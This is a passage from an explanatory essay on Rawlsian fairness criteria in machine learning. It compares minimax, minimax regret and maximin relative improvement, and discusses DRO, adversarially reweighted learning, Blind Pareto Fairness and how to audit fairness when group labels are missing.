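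The hospital could avoid this by applying minimax to the total loss from both programs. That is much harder when the programs belong to different organizations, such as a bank and an employer. The problem does not arise if the same group is worst off under every option in every system, because minimizing that group's loss in each system also minimizes its total loss. Franke's argument is therefore strongest when different systems disadvantage different groups.

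*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a published response to Franke, also argues that applying the principle locally is not enough. It suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may do more to reduce inequality. Those policies are closer to the purpose of Rawls's principle, but they would not help a hospital choose a model. A hospital can still have good reason to protect its worst-served patients without claiming that doing so makes society just.

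### Loopholes in the choice of groups

Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) object in *Rawlsian AI fairness loopholes* that developers can use the language of Rawlsian fairness to justify practices that increase inequality. They say that AI researchers and companies have "uniformly" adopted the idea that a technology is fair if it performs as well as possible for the least advantaged. This overstates the agreement, since many fairness methods require parity instead, but their objection does not depend on the claim of uniformity.

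One of the practices, "Subgroup Test Ballooning", is designing a product for early adopters first to get feedback sooner. A company could argue that the feedback will eventually improve the product for everyone, including those it serves worst. The difference principle would require more than the prospect of improvement, because the inequality has to benefit the least advantaged as much as any available alternative would.

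The other is "Snapshot-Representative Evaluation", which means testing a product on a representative sample of its current users. If a speech recognizer works so badly for speakers with some accent that few of them use it, the sample will include few of them. The developer may then report a low maximum group loss because the worst-served group is missing from the groups compared.

Jørgensen and Søgaard discuss an egalitarian alternative, but a parity metric computed on the same sample would also overlook people who could use the product but currently do not. The difference principle covers every member of society, so the omission comes from how developers choose the groups. They can reduce it by including these potential users.

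### Loss, regret and relative improvement

Even with the right groups, the group with the highest loss may not have the strongest claim. Suppose group A has a loss of 0.36 under model P and 0.35 under model Q, while group B has a loss of 0.05 under P and 0.34 under Q. Minimax chooses Q because its highest loss is 0.35 rather than 0.36, even though choosing Q over P raises B's loss by 0.29 and lowers A's by only 0.01.

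Minimax regret avoids this result. A group's regret under a model is its loss under that model minus the lowest loss any available model gives it. If P and Q are the only models, A's regret under P is 0.01 and B's regret under Q is 0.29, so minimax regret chooses P.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, compare such criteria by treating the groups as parties who have to agree on one model. If they fail to agree, they all get a simple baseline predictor, such as one that always outputs the average. Each group's ideal is the model it would choose for itself. Han and colleagues show that several training objectives correspond to known solutions of this bargaining problem, and they call minimizing the highest loss the "Rawlsian" one. Their own proposal is to maximize the smallest relative improvement,

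$$\rho_k(h) = \frac{L_k(h_0) - L_k(h)}{L_k(h_0) - L_k(h_k^*)},$$

where $h_0$ is the baseline and $h_k^*$ is the best available model for group $k$. A group with $\rho_k = 0.8$ gets 80 per cent of the improvement that was possible for it. With a baseline loss of 0.40 for both groups, the criteria compare P and Q as follows:

| Quantity | A under P | B under P | A under Q | B under Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
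| Loss | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.34 | Q |
| Gain over baseline | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.06 | Q |
| Regret | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | P |
| Relative improvement | 80% | 100% | 100% | 17% | P |

Minimax regret also has problems when one group has much more to gain than another. Han and colleagues predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their ages, using 2018 census survey data. The possible improvement over the baseline was roughly ten times as large for non-white workers. Minimax regret gave non-white workers 82 per cent of their possible improvement but gave white workers −74 per cent of theirs, so the model was worse than the baseline for white workers.

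If the possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, the minimax-regret model falls short of the ideal by 1.74 units for white workers and 1.8 for non-white workers. These shortfalls count as nearly equal under minimax regret. Maximin relative improvement gave both groups 57 per cent of their possible improvement, leaving shortfalls of 0.43 and 4.3 units. White workers were better off than under the baseline, but non-white workers gained about 2.5 units less than under minimax regret.

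Relative improvement never leaves a group worse off than the baseline, and rescaling one group's losses does not change the choice. But it can give great weight to tiny gains. If A's baseline loss were 0.36 instead of 0.40, A would get none of its possible improvement under P and all of it under Q, although its loss would still differ by only 0.01 between the two. B would get 17 per cent of its possible improvement under Q, so the criterion would switch to Q and accept the same large increase in B's loss as minimax does.

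With more than two groups, several models can tie for the largest minimum relative improvement, and some of them may be Pareto-dominated. Han and colleagues note that a leximin version resolves this by comparing the models' second-smallest improvements, then their third-smallest, and so on. Leximin can therefore be used with different views about what to compare between groups.

Under regret and relative improvement, a high loss doesn't count against a model if no available model could reduce it. This is reasonable when the outcomes are inherently unpredictable, but less so when A's lowest possible loss is 0.35 because developers collected inputs that suit B. Minimizing the highest loss at least takes into account how poorly A is served, even though choosing Q would do little to improve it.

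Relative improvement also uses a different benchmark from Rawls's. Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls measures mutual advantage from equal division, because gains measured from people's existing positions could carry over the injustice of those positions. Relative improvement measures gains from the baseline predictor, which can already have a much higher loss for one group than for another.

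## Protecting groups that the data do not name

Minimax training for known groups needs a record of each person's group in the training data, and often none exists. As Lahoti and colleagues note, US rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion or sex, and many online services never ask. Developers may also not know in advance which groups will need protection. Hashimoto and colleagues responded by training for the worst-off group among all possible groups above a chosen size, whoever its members are. They were also concerned because average-loss training can gradually drive a badly served group out of the data.

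### How retraining can drive a group away

People who get poor results from a speech recognizer tend to stop using it, so the next version has fewer of their recordings to learn from. As the group's weight in training shrinks, its loss rises and more of its members leave. Hashimoto and colleagues call this "disparity amplification". In their model, group $k$ has $n_k$ users in a given round, a fraction $\nu(L_k)$ of them stay after experiencing the loss $L_k$, and $b_k$ new users arrive:

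$$n_k^{\text{new}} = n_k\,\nu(L_k) + b_k.$$

In a variant of the earlier example, a model must give one output to two groups, whose correct values are −1 and +1, and the loss is the squared error. A fraction $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of each group's users stay, and the same number of newcomers join each group. A model trained to minimise average loss outputs the mean of the correct values across all users. If the groups are the same size, the mean is 0, both groups have a loss of 1, and 37 per cent of each group stays.

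If by chance the +1 group makes up 51 per cent of users, the mean moves to 0.02, and the losses become 0.96 for the larger group and 1.04 for the smaller one. About 38.3 per cent of the larger group and 35.3 per cent of the smaller group stay. After the newcomers arrive, the larger group's lead grows from 2 percentage points to about 2.2. While the lead is small, each round multiplies it by $3/e$, or about 1.10. The output eventually approaches +1, where the smaller group's loss is 4.

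Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general test for this kind of instability. When $K$ groups have equal sizes and equal losses, the balance is unstable if

$$\rho > \frac{K\,(1-\nu)}{|\nu'|},$$

where $\rho$ measures how strongly a shift in the mix of users changes the groups' losses, and $\nu'$ is the rate at which retention falls as the loss rises. In the example, $\rho$ is 4 and the right-hand side is $2(e-1)$, or about 3.4, so the fair answer of 0 is unstable.

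The retention rule can affect whether 0 is stable. If only a fraction $e^{-2 \times \text{loss}}$ of users stayed, evenly divided newcomers would make up most of the users in every round, and a small lead would shrink. With absolute error, no retention rule makes 0 stable, because the slightest majority decides the output.

### Training against every large enough group

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the average loss with the highest average loss that any reweighting of the data could produce, as long as the reweighted data stay within a set distance of the original. Hashimoto and colleagues measure that distance with the chi-squared divergence. If a reweighting $Q$ multiplies the weight of example $z$ by $w(z)$, its distance from the original distribution $P$ is

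$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(w(z)-1)^2\big].$$

Consider a group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data. Reweighting the data to represent this group alone multiplies no example's weight by more than $1/\alpha$, so $w - 1$ lies between $-1$ and $1/\alpha - 1$. If $\alpha$ is at most one half, the square of $w-1$ is never more than $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$. The group therefore lies inside a "ball" of radius $r = (1/\alpha-1)^2$ around the original data, and so does every larger group with a share up to one half. The worst case over the ball is at least as bad as the loss of any of these groups:

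$$L_k(h) \;\le\; \max_{Q:\, D(Q\|P)\le r}\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h;z)].$$

Minimizing the right-hand side lowers a ceiling on every such group's loss, although the program never learns who belongs to which group.

The ceiling can be much too high. For $\alpha = 0.1$ the radius is 81. But a group that shares no examples with the others has $w = 10$ on a tenth of the data and $w = 0$ on the rest, so its distance is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9. Any overlap with other groups makes the distance smaller, so a radius of 9 would have been enough. A ball of radius 81 also contains reweightings that put all the weight on about 1.2 per cent of the examples, so a developer who wanted to protect groups of 10 per cent would be training to protect far smaller ones.

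Searching the whole ball directly would be slow, so Hashimoto and colleagues use an equivalent "dual" form of the worst-case loss:

$$\min_\eta \;\Big\{\, C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell(h;z)-\eta,\,0)^2\big]} + \eta \,\Big\}.$$

The constant $C$ grows with the radius. Losses below the threshold $\eta$ contribute nothing, and the formula squares the amount by which higher losses exceed it. With a threshold of 0.5, a loss of 0.2 contributes 0, a loss of 0.6 contributes 0.01, and a loss of 1.0 contributes 0.25. Developers can treat the threshold as a setting to tune, so DRO requires only a small change to ordinary training.

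The bound is tight when everyone in a group has the same loss. It is loose when a group with a low average loss contains a few people with very high losses, because DRO may then concentrate on those people instead of the group with the highest average loss.

In a simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues repeatedly retrained a classifier for two groups that began with equal numbers of users and similar accuracy. In most runs with average-loss training, one group shrank and rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds. With DRO, its accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent. In a separate test of unequal group sizes, DRO kept accuracy at 75 per cent for a group that made up 1 per cent of the data.

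They also tested autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They built ten systems, using five mixtures of the two dialects and both training methods, and collected 1,000 responses from crowdworkers. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one dialect with a system's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would use the system for their own writing. They then used these answers to simulate how the user population would change over time. DRO raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, and slightly lowered both for Standard American English.

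These results are encouraging but indirect, because no service gained or lost users and the researchers assigned workers to a dialect regardless of how the workers wrote. The workers' comments also suggested that satisfaction rose because they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference that the training loss does not capture.

Hashimoto and colleagues connect the stability in the simulation to Rawls, who argued that the difference principle is stable because minorities consent to it and try to maintain it. The simulated users stay only because the predictions are good enough, which requires much less than accepting a principle as just.

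The method's inventors acknowledge two weaknesses. A mislabelled example usually has a high loss, so a collection of errors can look just like a neglected minority. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a later remedy, DORO, which discards a fraction of the examples with the highest losses. But DORO may also discard members of a real minority that the model serves very badly. Hashimoto and colleagues also consider DRO unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, admissions and predictions of criminality, because the people it concentrates on may not belong to the groups known to have suffered discrimination.

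### Learning where the errors are

Lahoti and colleagues tried to distinguish neglected groups from randomly mislabelled examples. Mislabelled examples may be scattered throughout the data, whereas members of a group often have features in common. For example, if a model makes many mistakes on people from certain postcodes who repaid their loans, a second model can learn to recognize that pattern even if nobody has recorded those people's race.

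Their method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), trains two models in alternation. The adversary sees each person's features and correct label, though not their group, and gives a score $f(x_i, y_i)$ between 0 and 1. Among $n$ examples, example $i$ gets the weight

$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j,y_j)}.$$

The adversary adjusts its scores to maximize the weighted loss, and the learner adjusts its predictions to minimize it. The 1 in the formula gives every example some weight. A linear adversary worked best in the experiments, since a more flexible one can single out individual outliers.

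Lahoti and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They used the Adult income data, records of law school students and the COMPAS data on reoffending. The table gives the AUC of the worst-served group, averaged over ten runs.

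| Method | Group labels in training? | Adult | Law school | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| DRO, tuned for overall AUC | No | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| ARL | No | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |
| Weighting by inverse group size | Yes | 0.876 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| MinDiff | Yes | 0.835 | 0.805 | 0.645 |

On the Adult and law school data, ARL did better than both standard training and weighting people by the inverse of their group's size, which requires group labels. It also raised overall AUC by about 0.01 on both datasets. On COMPAS, ARL did worse than standard training by 0.016, slightly more than its gain of 0.014 on Adult, though Lahoti and colleagues report no notable difference.

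They suggest two explanations for the COMPAS result. The labels are known to be noisy, so many of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. The groups are also hard to identify from the other data. A linear model could predict race with only 61 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on Adult and 94 per cent on the law school data. These figures are an imperfect guide to how identifiable the groups are, because when one group makes up most of the data, always guessing that group gives high accuracy.

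A further experiment supports the noise explanation. When Lahoti and colleagues flipped labels in the Adult data, ARL and DRO performed about equally well until the share of wrong labels passed 20 per cent, the minimum group size they had set for DRO. Beyond that point DRO deteriorated sharply. ARL deteriorated too, because its adversary also cannot distinguish a wrong prediction from a wrong label.

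MinDiff is a parity method that penalizes differences between groups during training. It produced small gaps in false positive rates between men and women, from 0.02 to 0.05, but its lowest group AUC was below ARL's on Adult and COMPAS. On the law school data, MinDiff's lowest group AUC was slightly higher, at 0.805 against ARL's 0.798. The comparison somewhat favours ARL, because MinDiff does not aim to raise the lowest AUC.

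### The smallest group that a model can protect

DRO restricts the possible groups by size, and ARL restricts them by how easily an adversary can recognize them. Without some such restriction, trying to protect every possible group produces a useless model. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, calculated how small the protected groups can be before this happens.

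Suppose each person's outcome is either 0 or 1, and the inputs predict it with 90 per cent certainty for everyone. An adversary may form a group from any people, using both their inputs and their outcomes. It can take the 10 per cent of people with the unlikely outcome and add an equal number with the same inputs and the likely outcome. The inputs don't help predict outcomes within this group, which is 20 per cent of the population, so no model can reliably do better than chance on it. A model that assigns every person a probability of one half therefore has the lowest worst-group loss.

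In general, for two common loss functions and $m$ possible outcomes, this collapse happens whenever the minimum group size is no greater than

$$\rho^* = m\; \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\min_y\, p(y \mid X)\Big].$$

In the example, $\rho^*$ is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The harder the outcomes are to predict, the larger the groups must be before a minimax model can do better than guessing.

In Blind Pareto Fairness, the developer chooses a minimum group size and trains the model to minimize the loss of the worst-off group of that size. In each round, the algorithm shifts weight towards the examples with the highest losses and retrains the model, but every example keeps at least a small positive weight. These positive weights make the model Pareto-efficient between the high-loss group and everyone else. DRO ignores losses below its threshold, so it may serve people with those losses worse than necessary. In the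 experiments, both methods reached similar losses for the worst group, but Blind Pareto Fairness generally did better for everyone else.

The collapse also appeared in practice. On the Adult data, Blind Pareto Fairness had an accuracy for black people of 52.5 per cent when the minimum group size was 15 per cent, 69.7 per cent when it was 35 per cent, and 88.0 per cent when it was 45 per cent. Black people make up 9.6 per cent of these data, so protecting every possible group of that size would have made the predictions almost useless to them. Martinez and colleagues found that ARL's predictions also usually moved towards coin-flipping when they gave its adversary a much more powerful network.

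Group labels are valuable because they let a developer protect a particular tenth of the population without also protecting every tenth that an adversary could assemble from the people the model gets wrong.

### Recent methods that use a few group labels

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, survey methods for data with missing group labels. They conclude that training for the worst case does not necessarily improve parity, although some studies found that it improved measures such as equalized odds. But they blur the two aims when they formally define "Rawlsian fairness" as minimizing the variance of the groups' average utilities. That is a parity criterion and would select M4, the levelled-down speech recognizer.

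Several methods from 2026 need no group labels in the training data but use them in a smaller validation set, which developers hold back to adjust and compare models. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the training examples into halves according to how clearly the model separates each example's class from the alternative, and uses the halves as substitutes for the unknown groups. It then refits the last layer of several candidate models on validation data with group labels, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0 per cent across the benchmarks, compared with 83.9 per cent for the best earlier method with the same access to labels.

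Noisy labels remain a problem even when every group is known. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, tested this on Waterbirds, an image set that usually shows water birds over water and land birds over land. A model that relies on the background can score well on average but fail on birds in unusual places. Group DRO, which gives more weight to known groups with high losses, reached 90.6 per cent accuracy on the worst group with the original labels, but 52.2 per cent after the researchers flipped 30 per cent of the training labels.

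The method POTER gives more weight to training images that resemble correctly labelled validation images from the rare groups, rather than using losses to set the weights. A land bird mislabelled "water bird" usually looks unlike the real water birds in the validation set, so it gets little weight. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, POTER still reached 85.3 per cent. The improvement depends on a representative validation set with trustworthy labels, which is easier to obtain for photographs of birds than for records of arrests or loan repayments.

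### Checking the result without group labels

A developer with no group labels can run DRO or ARL but cannot easily find out whether it worked. Lahoti and colleagues, who acknowledge this difficulty, could report the AUC of the worst-served group only because their datasets record race and sex, which they removed for training and restored for testing. Without those records, a developer can still measure the average loss of the worst-served tenth of examples. But that tenth may consist of unlucky individuals from every part of the population, so a lower loss for them does not show that any social group is better off.

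Guessing people's groups from names or addresses is risky. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that guessed race can hide real disparities or produce false ones, because the errors in the guesses may be related to the model's errors. Using guessed groups in training can also make a model less fair than before, according to *Grad2Fair* (2026).

Collecting labels for a sample of users is more reliable, but the sample may need to be large. Suppose a group makes up 5 per cent of users and the model is right for 80 per cent of its members. A random sample of 200 users would contain about ten people from the group, and the accuracy measured on them would typically be off by about 13 percentage points. Reducing the typical error to 2 points would take about 400 members of the group, which means sampling about 8,000 users. Sampling error is a greater problem for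 a criterion based on the worst group, because a group may appear worst only by chance.

The group that a model serves worst can change from one run to the next. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, audited models trained on US census survey data, using complete group labels for evaluation. Changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of data, changed the worst-served combination of race and sex in 58 per cent of comparisons. Tomar therefore recommends reporting how often the worst-served group changes between runs, along with that group's accuracy.

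A trusted third party could hold the group labels and report only each group's results to the developer. Wang and colleagues describe several such arrangements in their survey, but point out that some people would not trust the third party with their data and that the developer could not verify the labels.
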